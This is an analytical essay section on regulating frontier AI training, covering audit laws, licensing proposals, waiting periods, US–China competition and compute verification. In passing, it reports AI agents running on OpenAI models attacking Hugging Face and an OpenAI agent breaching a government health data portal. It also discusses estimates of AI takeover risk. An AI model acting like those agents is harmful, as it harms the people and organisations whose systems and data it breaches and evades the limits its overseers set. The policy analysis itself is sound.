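Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend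 on the result.

The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents and anything else it reasonably needs. It then reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

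An auditor could discover, for example, that a company had trained a model in breach of its framework. That would make a secret violation riskier, but the auditor couldn't order the company to stop. The law also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company could pass by following a weak one. Officials may not see all the evidence either, because the law guarantees them access only to a redacted report.

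California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois also goes beyond California by requiring these. The more important difference between the two laws is the audit.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that prepare California for more outside checks on AI systems. SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Neither CIO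 Dive nor McNerney's office mentions any power to stop training or release. California laws signed in 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date.

### China

China has no single law on frontier models and no compute threshold like those in Europe and the United States. Its main rules on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithms with the authorities. The assessments deal largely with political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways.

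Officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service in serious cases. Fines depend on other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. These powers allow officials to stop a public release, but the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

Separate trial rules on ethics in science, in force since 1 December 2023, do apply to research. Certain projects need approval from an ethics committee and then a review by outside experts before they begin. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. An authority might be able to use these rules to stop a frontier training run if the model fell within one of those categories. Of the laws discussed here, these rules come closest to requiring prior approval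 for training, though they were not written to limit capability.

### Washington and London

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to test frontier models or get permission to train them. An executive order of June 2026 led to testing frameworks for these models, but participation is voluntary, and Mondaq considers federal regulation unlikely. The government can still use other laws to stop a release, as it did that month when an export directive took Fable 5 off the market.

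In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

In the United Kingdom, no statute requires a developer to submit a model to the AI Security Institute, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and recommended giving the institute statutory powers. By then the government had hinted at an AI bill but not published a consultation on one.

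| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty | What an authority could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risk, report incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release in the EU; internal use is uncertain; no express power over training |
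| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents and internal risks | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Nothing directly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that assess or audit AI | Follow state rules for assessments and auditors | 1 January 2027 by the usual rule | No penalty for developers known | Nothing, as far as is known |
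| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | Nothing directly; training, use or release without the statement is illegal |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus annual audits | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | Nothing directly; training, use or release without the statement is illegal |
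| China's generative AI measures | Public services in mainland China, with no compute threshold | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence opinion | 15 August 2023 | Set by other laws | Release to the public |
| China's trial ethics rules | Listed kinds of research, with no compute threshold | Ethics approval and expert review before work begins | 1 December 2023 | Varies | Possibly training, if the project is of a listed kind |
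| US federal law | No law specific to frontier training | Voluntary testing | Not applicable | None for refusing tests | Release, through export controls |
| UK | No law specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing | Not applicable | None for refusing tests | Nothing specific to frontier models |

### Enforcement so far

No authority is publicly known to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. Investigations may also be under way privately. California keeps incident reports and internal-risk summaries out of its public records, and its first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 2027.

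In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as having High cybersecurity capability, without the protection against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required this protection only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A court could settle what the framework meant only if the attorney general brought a case, but OpenAI could remove the ambiguity itself by rewriting the passage in its own favour.

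## What would a legal limit on training add?

The state laws on frontier models penalise a company for breaking its safety framework, but the company writes that framework itself. A legal limit on training would let an outside authority decide whether the company may train a model, or what it must do first. Politicians, researchers and Amodei had all proposed such limits by December 2026. One important difference is whether the company can start training before the authority acts. A licensing law makes the company wait for permission, while a law that only lets the authority block a run allows the company to go ahead unless it is blocked.

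### Permission before training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a licensing system run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the department's rules were ready. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 12 times that many operations.

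A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, covering any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Officials deciding whether to license a training run would have no finished model to test, so they would have to judge the company's security, the behaviour of its earlier models and its plans for monitoring the new one. They could also give permission in stages, so that the company trains up to a certain amount of compute, tests a saved copy, and continues only if the results are acceptable. They would need to inspect the company to check any of this. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission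 to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies instead of training runs. Her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, is modeled on national bank charters. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company that trained a new generation of models every four months would train about 30 generations between renewals, so a charter alone would be a weak limit on training. Jayapal would also require federal approval before a company releases a high-risk system.

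### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies must assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
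- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved third party tests the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release through a clear procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must admit them, as Anthropic already does voluntarily.
- **A waiting period.** A company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the agency can extend the wait.
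- **Pacing by capability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

For the last principle, Amodei considered a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He preferred to require safeguards at each level and let an agency set the levels, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

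These principles would let officials stop a training run, which no US law on frontier models does now. But a company could start one without permission, so officials would have to find the danger and act in time. Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much force, because he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

### How much would a waiting period slow a company down?

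Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would keep AI systems from improving their successors faster and faster, and give people time for longer safety tests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

Suppose that a company takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and that a wait of 75 days stops all work on the next one:

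- Without the wait: 365 ÷ 120 ≈ 3.0 generations a year
- With the wait: 365 ÷ (120 + 75) ≈ 1.9 generations a year

The real effect would be smaller because work would not stop. Researchers could prepare data, install chips and even begin a training run that they had designed without the new model's help. As under Anthropic's 14-day rule, they could also keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one does, 75 days of work with the previous model achieves as much as 75/s days with the new one. Each generation then takes:

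120 + 75 − 75/s days

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the previous one | Days per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 127 | 2.9 |
| 1.25 times | 135 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 158 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 188 | 1.9 |

The top two rows are probably closest to the present. Anthropic privately estimated in August that all its AI tools together made its research slightly less than twice as fast, so the speedup from one new model over the previous one should be much smaller. A 75-day wait would then delay the company's research by a week or two per generation.

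The wait would matter much more if AI research accelerated sharply. Suppose a new model could produce its successor in ten days, while the previous model was too weak to help. A 75-day wait for each model would cut the number of generations the company could go through in a year from 36 to 4.3 (365 ÷ 85).

That pace is still faster than the three generations a year in the first example. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI objected that nothing in Amodei's proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", as Common Dreams reports. On this arithmetic he is right, unless the agency uses its power to extend the wait.

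The law would also have to define a "much more capable" model. Otherwise a company could make ten small improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed stricter limits in the summer of 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published their open letter on pacing. Its paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, describes four options, which the researchers call tentative and say they worked out in less than a week.

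The simplest legal limit is a temporary pause on training. The government would require companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Companies could keep earning money but would have no computing power left for training. An inspector would only need to check what the chips were doing, not decide which experiments were dangerous. Companies could still prepare training data in advance and find cheaper ways to run their models. The researchers regard this pause as a stopgap.

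A looser version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay for the work and then give the results to its rivals. But companies might avoid safety experiments that would expose their best methods, so the researchers suggest starting with only about 5% for safety research.

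The third option is a waiting period like Amodei's, but about three to four times as long. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new generation arrived every 120 days, their researchers would be working with models two or three generations old. The public would usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should have little objection, since if they are right, the rule would hardly hold companies back.

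The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below, for example, 1% a month. This limit would reward a company for any measure that makes its work safer, such as choosing a design that is less efficient but that people can monitor.

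A limit of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a takeover within a year would be about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶). The researchers point out that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose 1% because, in their illustrative example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover, which the United States acting alone could reduce to about 40% at best. Nobody has a tested method for estimating this risk, so two competent assessors might differ by a factor of ten. A company could therefore be within the limit by one estimate and far over it by the other.

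The researchers would start with the pause, then move to either the reserved computing power or the nine-month rule as officials learned to run these better but harder options. They disagree about whether strict limits would do good now, but they all want such limits in place by the time AI can fully automate programming. Their median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030.

### What Congress is considering

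The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Sanders intends to bring it back in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the bill covers it only if it also earned the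 operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill would give officials a way to stop a dangerous system but would not require developers to get permission to train one.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters story cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

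Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has resisted calls for stricter rules and could veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Before 2029, a narrow bipartisan bill therefore has a better chance of becoming law than a ban. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

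### What a law adds to a promise

A law binds even companies that would never have promised to limit their training. This matters most in a race, because one company that refuses to slow down can lead the others to abandon their own limits. A law can also compel companies to give outsiders access. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's published evidence and whether British officials could test Mythos 5.1, but it would not be able to refuse an inspector with a legal right to see its records.

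A company can withdraw its own promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it would have to persuade legislators to change a law. A law can also punish a breach, though the penalty has to be large enough to deter one. If a company expected $20 billion from a training run, it could pay the Kill Switch Act's highest fine for 1,000 days before it lost money. Prison sentences or a court order to switch off the computers would be harder to treat as a business expense.

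*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides some evidence on what different authorities can do. It compares 20 ways of governing AI models in use, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and switching a model off. Ansari rated each measure in four settings as a main lever, a supporting measure, irrelevant, or impossible because of how the setting works.

| Setting | Main lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Impossible |
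|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set by cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| National law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| International agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-regulation by AI companies | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation scored lowest. Its one main tool was making a model's written reasoning available for monitoring, because companies can agree to this more easily than a legislature can require it. Cloud platforms scored higher than national law because every request to a model they host passes through their systems.

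The ratings are Ansari's own judgements. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 measures, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five, but only rated how ready the technology was. Nobody else checked the ratings in the table. Ansari's definition of self-regulation also excludes independent certifiers, which is why he rated three methods of proving what a model did as impossible under self-regulation. An industry that accredited its own independent auditors might score better. The comparison is about models in use, so it supports the case for legal limits on training only indirectly. However, the main weakness he found in self-regulation is that it cannot bind a company that refuses to take part, and this applies equally to training.

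### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ferguson's objection to an antitrust exemption was partly a warning about this. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules written for developers with "armies of lawyers" would let those developers shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). According to the newsletter AI Central, the White House accord is preparation for regulatory capture. If Congress turned the accord's four steps into law, the six companies that signed would already have the necessary staff and committees, while their competitors would have to pay to create them.

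High thresholds are a good answer to this complaint. A start-up that spent $20 million on computing power would be far below the Kill Switch Act's threshold and would have no obligations under it. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds, in the UA.News article, that industries usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and mostly distrust the companies.

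Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and exempting small companies does not prevent that. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's principles but points out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, particularly its provisions on state laws, according to UA.News.

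The October draft is stronger evidence than Amodei's essay of what Anthropic wanted from Congress at the time, because lobbying affects legislation more directly. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Common Dreams also reports a related argument from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so officials who judge models one at a time may end up giving a "stamp of approval" to companies that continue dangerously. Public officials with their own testers and budget would depend less on the companies' assurances, but they would still have no reliable way to predict the danger. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer a pause or a simple cap to case-by-case approval.

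### Can a law keep up?

Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI three years ago, and Senator John Hickenlooper told WFTV that there had not been enough progress since. Any law Congress passes may also cover the wrong things. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill would probably not have covered the event that prompted it.

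Legislators can avoid some of this by letting an agency choose the measure, as Congress did for nuclear safety. Amodei wants an agency to set the capability levels, and the Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department adjust what counts as "advanced" AI. The AI Futures researchers propose that officials test companies' unreleased models and tighten the limits on computing power if capabilities are still rising too fast. Congress would need to grant such powers explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

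An agency can also be slow to make new rules, since it usually has to consult the public and defend the rules in court. It can act much faster on a single case. The Commerce Department was able to take Fable 5 off the market three days after its release because it already had the authority. Because Congress is slow, there is reason to create emergency powers before they are needed.

### Who restrains the regulator?

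Giving an agency that much freedom makes abuse easier. Officials could block a company that had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous model because its owner was a political ally. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but does not explain how to make the officials who could shut it down behave well. Some of the proposals do little to address this. The Kill Switch Act would make the Department of Homeland Security consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown, but they all answer to the same president. If Congress had to approve each large company's charter, as Jayapal proposes, a company's survival could depend on its political allies there.

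The AI Futures researchers point out that some limits are easier to abuse than others. If every company must reserve 70% of its computing power for customers, an official can't easily single one out, and a false report about computing power leaves evidence that others can check. If the limit depends on an assessor's estimate of risk, it is very hard to prove that the assessor was biased. A limit on risk tracks the danger most closely, but it is also the easiest to misuse. A country whose citizens distrust their government therefore has good reason to choose a cruder rule, such as the one on computing power.

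Ordinary legal protections would help too. A new law could require officials to give written reasons, let a company appeal quickly to a court, and make an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. Even without a new law, the government has powers it can misuse, as the unexplained June directive showed. A new law would improve on that only if Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to avoid the new procedure.

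### Could liability do the job instead?

Under tort law, people can sue a company for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Legislators don't have to choose a measure such as training compute in advance, because a court looks at what the company knew and did. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to prevent harm that others would otherwise bear. If careless training led to a cyberattack that cost hospitals $500 million, a large developer could pay for the damage, and other developers would take more care.

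Liability works badly for the largest harms. Even if the company in the earlier example were certain to lose in court, it could pay for only 1% of the damage from a disaster. Victims might also be unable to prove which model harmed them or what the company should have done differently, and a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Courts can sometimes forbid an activity in advance, but to stop a secret training run, someone would first have to know about it and show that it was likely to cause harm.

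Amodei therefore wants both regulation and liability. He and Mowshowitz think companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI rule. Liability of this kind would also soften the effect of a weak or captured law, because a company could not use the regulator's approval as a complete defence.

### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can override state laws on a subject, a power known as preemption. A federal law can set minimum requirements that states may exceed (a floor) or bar states from going further (a ceiling). Lieu explained the appeal of a single standard by asking AI companies whether they wanted rules from the federal government or from 50 states. Without one, a company that operates nationally might have to satisfy several different audits of the same model.

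The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California probably could not then restore the audits it dropped from SB 53. In November, Trahan published a summary of a different version that would override weaker state laws and keep stricter ones, but no bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Lotz reports that Amodei wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which is hard to reconcile with the draft his company's lobbyists promoted a month earlier.

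How much harm a federal ceiling on state AI rules would do depends on the law that comes with it. The Senate draft would override state AI laws but would also let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that California, New York and Illinois have not given their own officials. Supporters of strict limits might reasonably accept that exchange. They would be worse off if the federal law only required disclosure, because states could not pass stricter rules even if Congress took years to act again. Mowshowitz would allow preemption for subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, where conflicting rules are mainly a nuisance, but not for the safety of frontier models.

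## Would a national limit only move development abroad?

A government can limit training only where its laws or its influence reach. Opponents of strict US rules argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead and build the most capable systems with less care. They say the limit would then make everyone less safe, because the dangerous system would still exist and a less careful developer would control it.

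This argument holds only if China is close enough to overtake the United States while the limit lasts. Chinese companies must also want to keep developing more capable AI, have the chips to do so, and take less care than American companies would. Finally, the two governments must be unable to agree to slow down together. The evidence from 2026 supports some of these claims much better than others.

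### How long would the American lead last?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They argue from this that a halt must cover every country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, also thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

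A six-month lead is too short for a long pause, but a law that only slows companies uses up the lead more gradually. If a limit slows American progress by a fraction f, and China keeps the pace American companies had before the limit, the lead lasts 6/f months. The table includes Amodei's waiting period, assumed to be 75 days for each 120-day generation of models, as in the earlier example.

| Limit on US companies | Slowdown | How long a six-month lead lasts |
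|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 100% | 6 months |
| Half speed | 50% | 12 months |
| 75-day wait, if each new model doubles the speed of research | 24% | 25 months |
| 75-day wait, if each new model makes research 25% faster | 11% | 54 months |

The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against a modest slowdown. The lead might last longer than the table suggests, because Chinese companies learn from American research and products, and slower American progress would give them less to learn from. It might end sooner if a Chinese company were the first to use AI to sharply speed up its own research.

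### Chips and export controls

US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind". Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

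Bessent was defending his government's policy. Even if he is right about chips, China can be years behind in making them and only months behind in AI models, because its companies can use older chips in larger numbers or rent better ones abroad. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to stop the renting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its better Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

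Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, because they make it harder for China to catch up. But they also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where American officials raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

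China can retaliate as well. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of the month.

### Would China carry on, and with less care?

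Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, another spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" groups (界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

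China did not promise to limit training in any of these statements. But Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese official could therefore make the same objection, that slowing down would only put China further behind a country that refuses limits. Each government can point to the other as its reason for continuing, so both help maintain the situation that this part of the objection describes.

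It is also not clear that Chinese companies are less careful than American ones. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The best evidence that Chinese companies are less careful is that most of the major ones publish their models' weights, which nobody could recall if a model proved dangerous.

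Racing could also make China less careful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a government may develop its own AI recklessly if it expects the United States to gain overwhelming power from the technology. It might even attack to stop the American project, though researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. People who argue that the United States must not slow down usually consider the danger of losing the lead but not these dangers of keeping it.

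### Whose promise could China believe?

The same objection applies to voluntary restraint. If Anthropic stopped training, Chinese companies would gain on it just as they would if a law had stopped it, and American rivals that kept training would gain too. A company's promise might help if it persuaded China to slow down, but Chinese officials would first have to believe it.

Patell and Guest study a related promise, in which the United States would commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Adding consequences for breaking a promise, which researchers in international relations call tying hands, can make the promise believable. A law does this better than a company's announcement, because courts can punish a breach and Congress has to vote in public to repeal the law.

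Chinese officials may also want to hear from Washington, no matter what a company says. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government has given them some reason to think this way by awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million.

Even a law would not fully reassure a rival. If secretly breaking it could give the United States a decisive advantage, ordinary penalties would be too small to deter it. A new president might also have different aims, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefited. China would have better reason to believe a law, but it would still want to check what American companies were doing, and the United States would want the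 same access in China. In the payoff model for rival companies, a better chance of detection could make up for a weak penalty. Detection matters even more between states, which can hardly fine each other.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. Inspectors can count chips, which come from only a few factories, even though they cannot see algorithms. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

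| Question | Ways to answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | Factory and sales records, compulsory reports by owners | Smuggled chips may leave no record |
| Where are they? | Satellite images, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers, location checks built into chips | States may refuse access to military sites, and small sites are harder to notice |
| What are they doing? | Inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, devices that distinguish training from ordinary use | A state may defeat the devices or fear that they will expose its secrets |

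If countries did not trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to verify but expensive, because companies could no longer earn money from the models they already had.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine checks like these with controls built into the chips, and call the result a Compute Pause Button. The name is a metaphor for three groups of measures:

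- **Hardware.** A chip could have a cap on its operations, need a renewed licence to keep working, connect only to a fixed set of other chips, or run only certain models.
- **Tracing.** Authorities would track key materials, keep a global register of chips and record each change of owner. Sellers would check who their customers were.
- **Law.** Governments would control exports and limit how many chips factories could make.

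They compare the system to income tax. A legislature defines what people owe, employers withhold it before paying wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. A cap built into a chip resembles withholding because it would prevent a forbidden training run instead of punishing the developer later. Since better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold, a panel of experts would revise it regularly, using broad tests to detect when developers could reach the same ability with less compute.

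Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of this hardware is not ready. Barnett says that monitoring devices have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. Caps built into new chips would not limit the chips that companies already own, so inspectors would have to keep visiting data centres for years.

### A proposed agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues have drafted the agreement that such checks would serve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. Companies could keep using today's models, but new training runs would fall under two thresholds:

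- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

These limits are very strict. The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU AI Act's, and the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed it by a factor of 120. Scher and colleagues estimate that, among 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 took four times the permitted amount of computation to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took five times. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

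Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training runs at 40% of that speed, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A single small site could therefore complete a run that needs approval without inspectors noticing, but could not easily complete a banned one. Training spread over many small sites would be faster, and Barnett suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters if such training becomes practical.

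The agreement would also restrict research into more capable AI and into methods that would make the limits harder to verify. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the faster rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need less than the upper threshold within seven months. He concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, but this is feasible only because few people can advance the frontier.

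Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring nearly all other countries into the agreement they propose by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits and, if necessary, imposing economic sanctions. They think a deal between only those two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they offer a version that governments could introduce in stages.

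### The closing window

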